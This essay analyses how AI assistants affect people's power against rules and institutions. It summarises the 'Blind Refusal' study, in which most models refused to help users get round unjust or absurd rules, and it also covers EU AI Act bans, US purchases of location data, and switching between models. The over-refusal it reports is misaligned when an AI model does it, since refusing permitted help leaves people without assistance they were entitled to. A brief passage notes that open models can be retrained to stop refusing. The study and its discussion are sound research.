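People also can't use an agent to escape a rule if it refuses to help. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how language models respond when people want to get round rules that don't deserve obedience. The researchers had a Google model write 1,290 requests from invented users. For comparison, about 200 concerned fair rules that were properly applied. The rest concerned rules that came from an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, were applied unfairly, or had an obvious exception in the user's case. One user was a journalist trying to get round censorship in a dictatorship.

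Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where the user wanted to do something a model would have other reasons to refuse, such as forging a document. The researchers then sent the remaining requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as step-by-step reasoning turned on or off.

The models refused 14,650 of 19,430 requests (75.4%) to get round bad rules. They distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent, helping with the other 24.6% of these requests but only 4.2% of those about good rules. Some of the caution was unrelated to the rules, since 57.4% of the requests about bad rules called for knowledge that other people could use to cause harm. But the models still refused 59.6% of the rest.

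There were too many answers for people to read easily, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, judge them. It classified each answer as help, outright refusal or deflection, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden. It rated its own family of models the least helpful, with help rates between 7.7% and 10.8%, which suggests it did not favour them. Two people also checked 200 of its classifications and agreed with it almost perfectly (0.89 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). GPT-5.4 was less reliable at judging the models' reasoning. It classified more than half of the refusals as discussing whether the rule deserved obedience, but the human reviewers found such discussion less often.

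The 75.4% overstates how often the models left people without any help. It includes answers that offered sympathy and suggested a complaint or a lawyer. That might be the best advice for a tenant in a country with working courts, though it would be useless to the journalist. The researchers also left out requests for help with a legal challenge, so their results are weak evidence about Krier's hope of cheap appeals and much more relevant to people who have no way to appeal.

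### How refusals help whoever writes the rules

Rules have always been weaker in practice than on paper, partly because people tell each other how to get round them. Suppose 100 tenants want to do something that their landlord's unjust rule forbids, and 40 find a way by asking in an online forum. If they all ask an assistant instead, and it helps only a quarter of those who would have succeeded, 10 will get round the rule. By Dahl's measure, the landlord's power over these tenants rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though the landlord has not hired anyone, watched anyone or changed the rule.

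If an assistant turned tenants away, they could still go to the forum, so the real effect would be smaller at first. But Pattison and colleagues warn that if people take their questions to private chats, the forums will stop accumulating answers. Later tenants would then have fewer places to look.

But there are good reasons for this caution. A model usually can't check a user's story. Someone who asks how to disable a landlord's camera could be a tenant the landlord is spying on, or a burglar. In the study, the injustice was obvious and the user was telling the truth, but if models helped everyone with a sympathetic story, burglars would make one up. The advice could also harm the user if it is wrong and a court upholds the rule.

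A company that taught its model which of the world's laws deserve obedience would also gain power that nobody had voted to give it. This objection is strongest for contested laws, such as those on abortion or drugs, and very weak for an employer's ban on wearing red, where the worker who breaks the rule takes all the risk. A sensible assistant could be strict when breaking a rule might hurt someone else and much more relaxed when it could not. The study suggests that models are not yet good at making this distinction, since they refused most of the requests that involved no dangerous knowledge.

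### Europe's bans on scoring and prediction

If people can't get round a system themselves, the law might stop anyone from using it on them. The European Union's AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and some predictions of who will commit a crime, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

The ban on social scoring covers AI that rates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies to companies as well as governments, but only if the score leads to bad treatment that is in a part of life unrelated to the one the data came from, or that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives examples from the Commission's guidelines, such as a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from social media activity.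 Banks may still score borrowers on relevant financial data, and insurers and fraud investigators may use scores too.

This ban would probably have covered the Dutch tax authority's model, since the guidelines use a similar system as an example. But it would not have covered the repayment rule that caused most of the financial damage. Russia's military draft register would also fall outside a ban on AI systems, because it relies on a database and a change in the law.

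The ban on predicting crime is narrower still. According to the text quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, it applies to predictions about a person "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality. It does not apply if an officer bases the assessment on verifiable facts linked to a crime and uses AI in support. Another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series explains that the ban also excludes predictions about places or administrative offences, and systems used exclusively for national security. European police could therefore use a program like PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, without breaking this ban.

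Enforcement has barely begun. The two bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In May 2026 member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about social scoring, no regulator had announced any action under that ban. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, reported in September that it had completed its first checks on banned practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The Act's first big enforcement test is over incidents at AI labs, not the bans, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission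 is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Companies respond to deterrence as people do. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the newest ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But if the chance of punishment is 1%, the expected cost of a 7% fine is only 0.07% of turnover. A few early cases against social scoring might deter it more than a larger maximum fine would.

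The Act doesn't ban most of the commercial and administrative tools that could increase control over people. It classes AI for credit scoring, recruitment and managing workers as high-risk, so companies may use it if they meet conditions such as human oversight. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026) and postponed the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027 (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Some groups have asked the Commission to add debt collection to the high-risk list, but the Commission has so far promised only to monitor it.

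### Records that American agencies can buy

American law limits the government's power to demand people's location records from companies, but leaves it room to buy them. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, the Court extended this protection to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. But agencies hold that the rule covers only records they force a company to produce, so they buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

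These purchases can involve very large amounts of data. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

Agencies bought and combined such records before language models existed, usually by matching a name or phone number across databases. Language models also let an analyst search for everyone with a given characteristic, for example by asking who is likely to join a protest against immigration raids. The answers may be wrong, and an analyst may trust them too much. One study that Just Security cites found that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%.

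Congress could close the gap with an ordinary law. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying some kinds of sensitive data without a warrant, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar bills were still pending in July 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys Uuk mentions. That may improve a new law's chances, although the earlier bill stalled despite bipartisan support. A ban on federal purchases would still leave employers and insurers free to buy the same records.

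The gap also creates a problem for Krier's proposal. A personal agent would hold information about what its owner eats, earns, fears and will put up with, which reveals far more than a list of places visited. If the company behind the agent could sell that information, the government might be able to buy it. Krier wants users to have complete control over their profiles and suggests technical methods for agents to bargain without revealing the underlying data. Without such protections, people who use agents to gain some power over their landlords could end up giving the government much more information about themselves.

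### Switching to another model

Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal, because he expects people to leave an agent that serves someone else's interests. *Blind Refusal* provides some evidence that switching can help. A user whom GPT-5.4 turned away could have tried xAI's Grok-4, which helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules. But Grok-4 also helped with 33.5% of the requests about good rules, so it was more permissive rather than better at telling good rules from bad ones.

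If each model independently refused 75.4% of such requests, a user who tried four models would get help from at least one about 68% of the time. A government with several suppliers is likely to find a willing one for the same reason. In practice, the models would refuse many of the same requests, so trying more of them would help less than the 68% figure suggests.

The number of separate models matters more than the number of brands. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, can afford to train the largest models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, but these included Oracle, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA, which are known mainly for computing services or chips. Krier himself expects many specialised agents to be built on a few common models. If a hundred assistants ran on four models, a change in one company's policy could affect dozens of them.

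Open models, whose weights are published for anyone to download and run, offer a way out of this. No supplier can read the owner's questions or cut the owner off, and a skilled owner can retrain the model to stop refusing. But publishing the weights doesn't make a model helpful. The three open families in the study, Qwen, GLM and Nemotron, all helped with fewer requests about bad rules than Grok-4 did. Most people also lack the equipment to run a large model and the skill to retrain it, so they would depend on someone else for both.

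Governments can download open models too. A police force that no AI company would supply could use one to read people's messages. Open models make it harder to deny AI to anyone, whether citizen or ruler. They probably help citizens most where the obstacle is a company's policy, and least where the ruler already controls the police and the border.

Switching may also become harder the better an agent works. Krier thinks switching costs could approach zero, but he also wants agents to learn their owners' preferences over many conversations. Someone who left such an agent after five years would have to teach a new one their preferences from scratch, unless the law let them take their profile along. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents, argues that much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent that belongs to a shopping site can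 help its user choose among that site's products, but the site has no reason to let it recommend a rival.

### A trial in which the office can respond

Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which personal agents help people at a community event meet, arrange dinners and negotiate shared decisions. The experiment could show whether agents represent their owners faithfully, but people attending the same event have much less reason for conflict than a benefit claimant and a benefit office.

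A better test would take people whose benefits an office had just cut and offer a random half of them an AI assistant to prepare their appeals. Independent reviewers would decide which cuts had been wrong. The trial should cover whole districts and run for at least two years, so that offices had time to respond, which they could do by asking for more documents, taking longer to reply or using AI to reject appeals. If claimants with assistants got many more wrongful cuts reversed than those without, and still did in the second year, AI would have loosened the office's control. If the advantage disappeared as offices adapted, a better assistant would do little for claimants, who would need faster tribunals or stricter limits on what offices can demand.

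Researchers could also repeat the *Blind Refusal* study with pairs of requests in which one user truthfully describes an unjust rule and the other invents an injustice to get around a fair one. If models could learn to help only the truthful user, the main argument for making them cautious would be much weaker. Otherwise, people facing unjust rules would have to choose between an assistant that often refuses them and one that also helps people who are lying.
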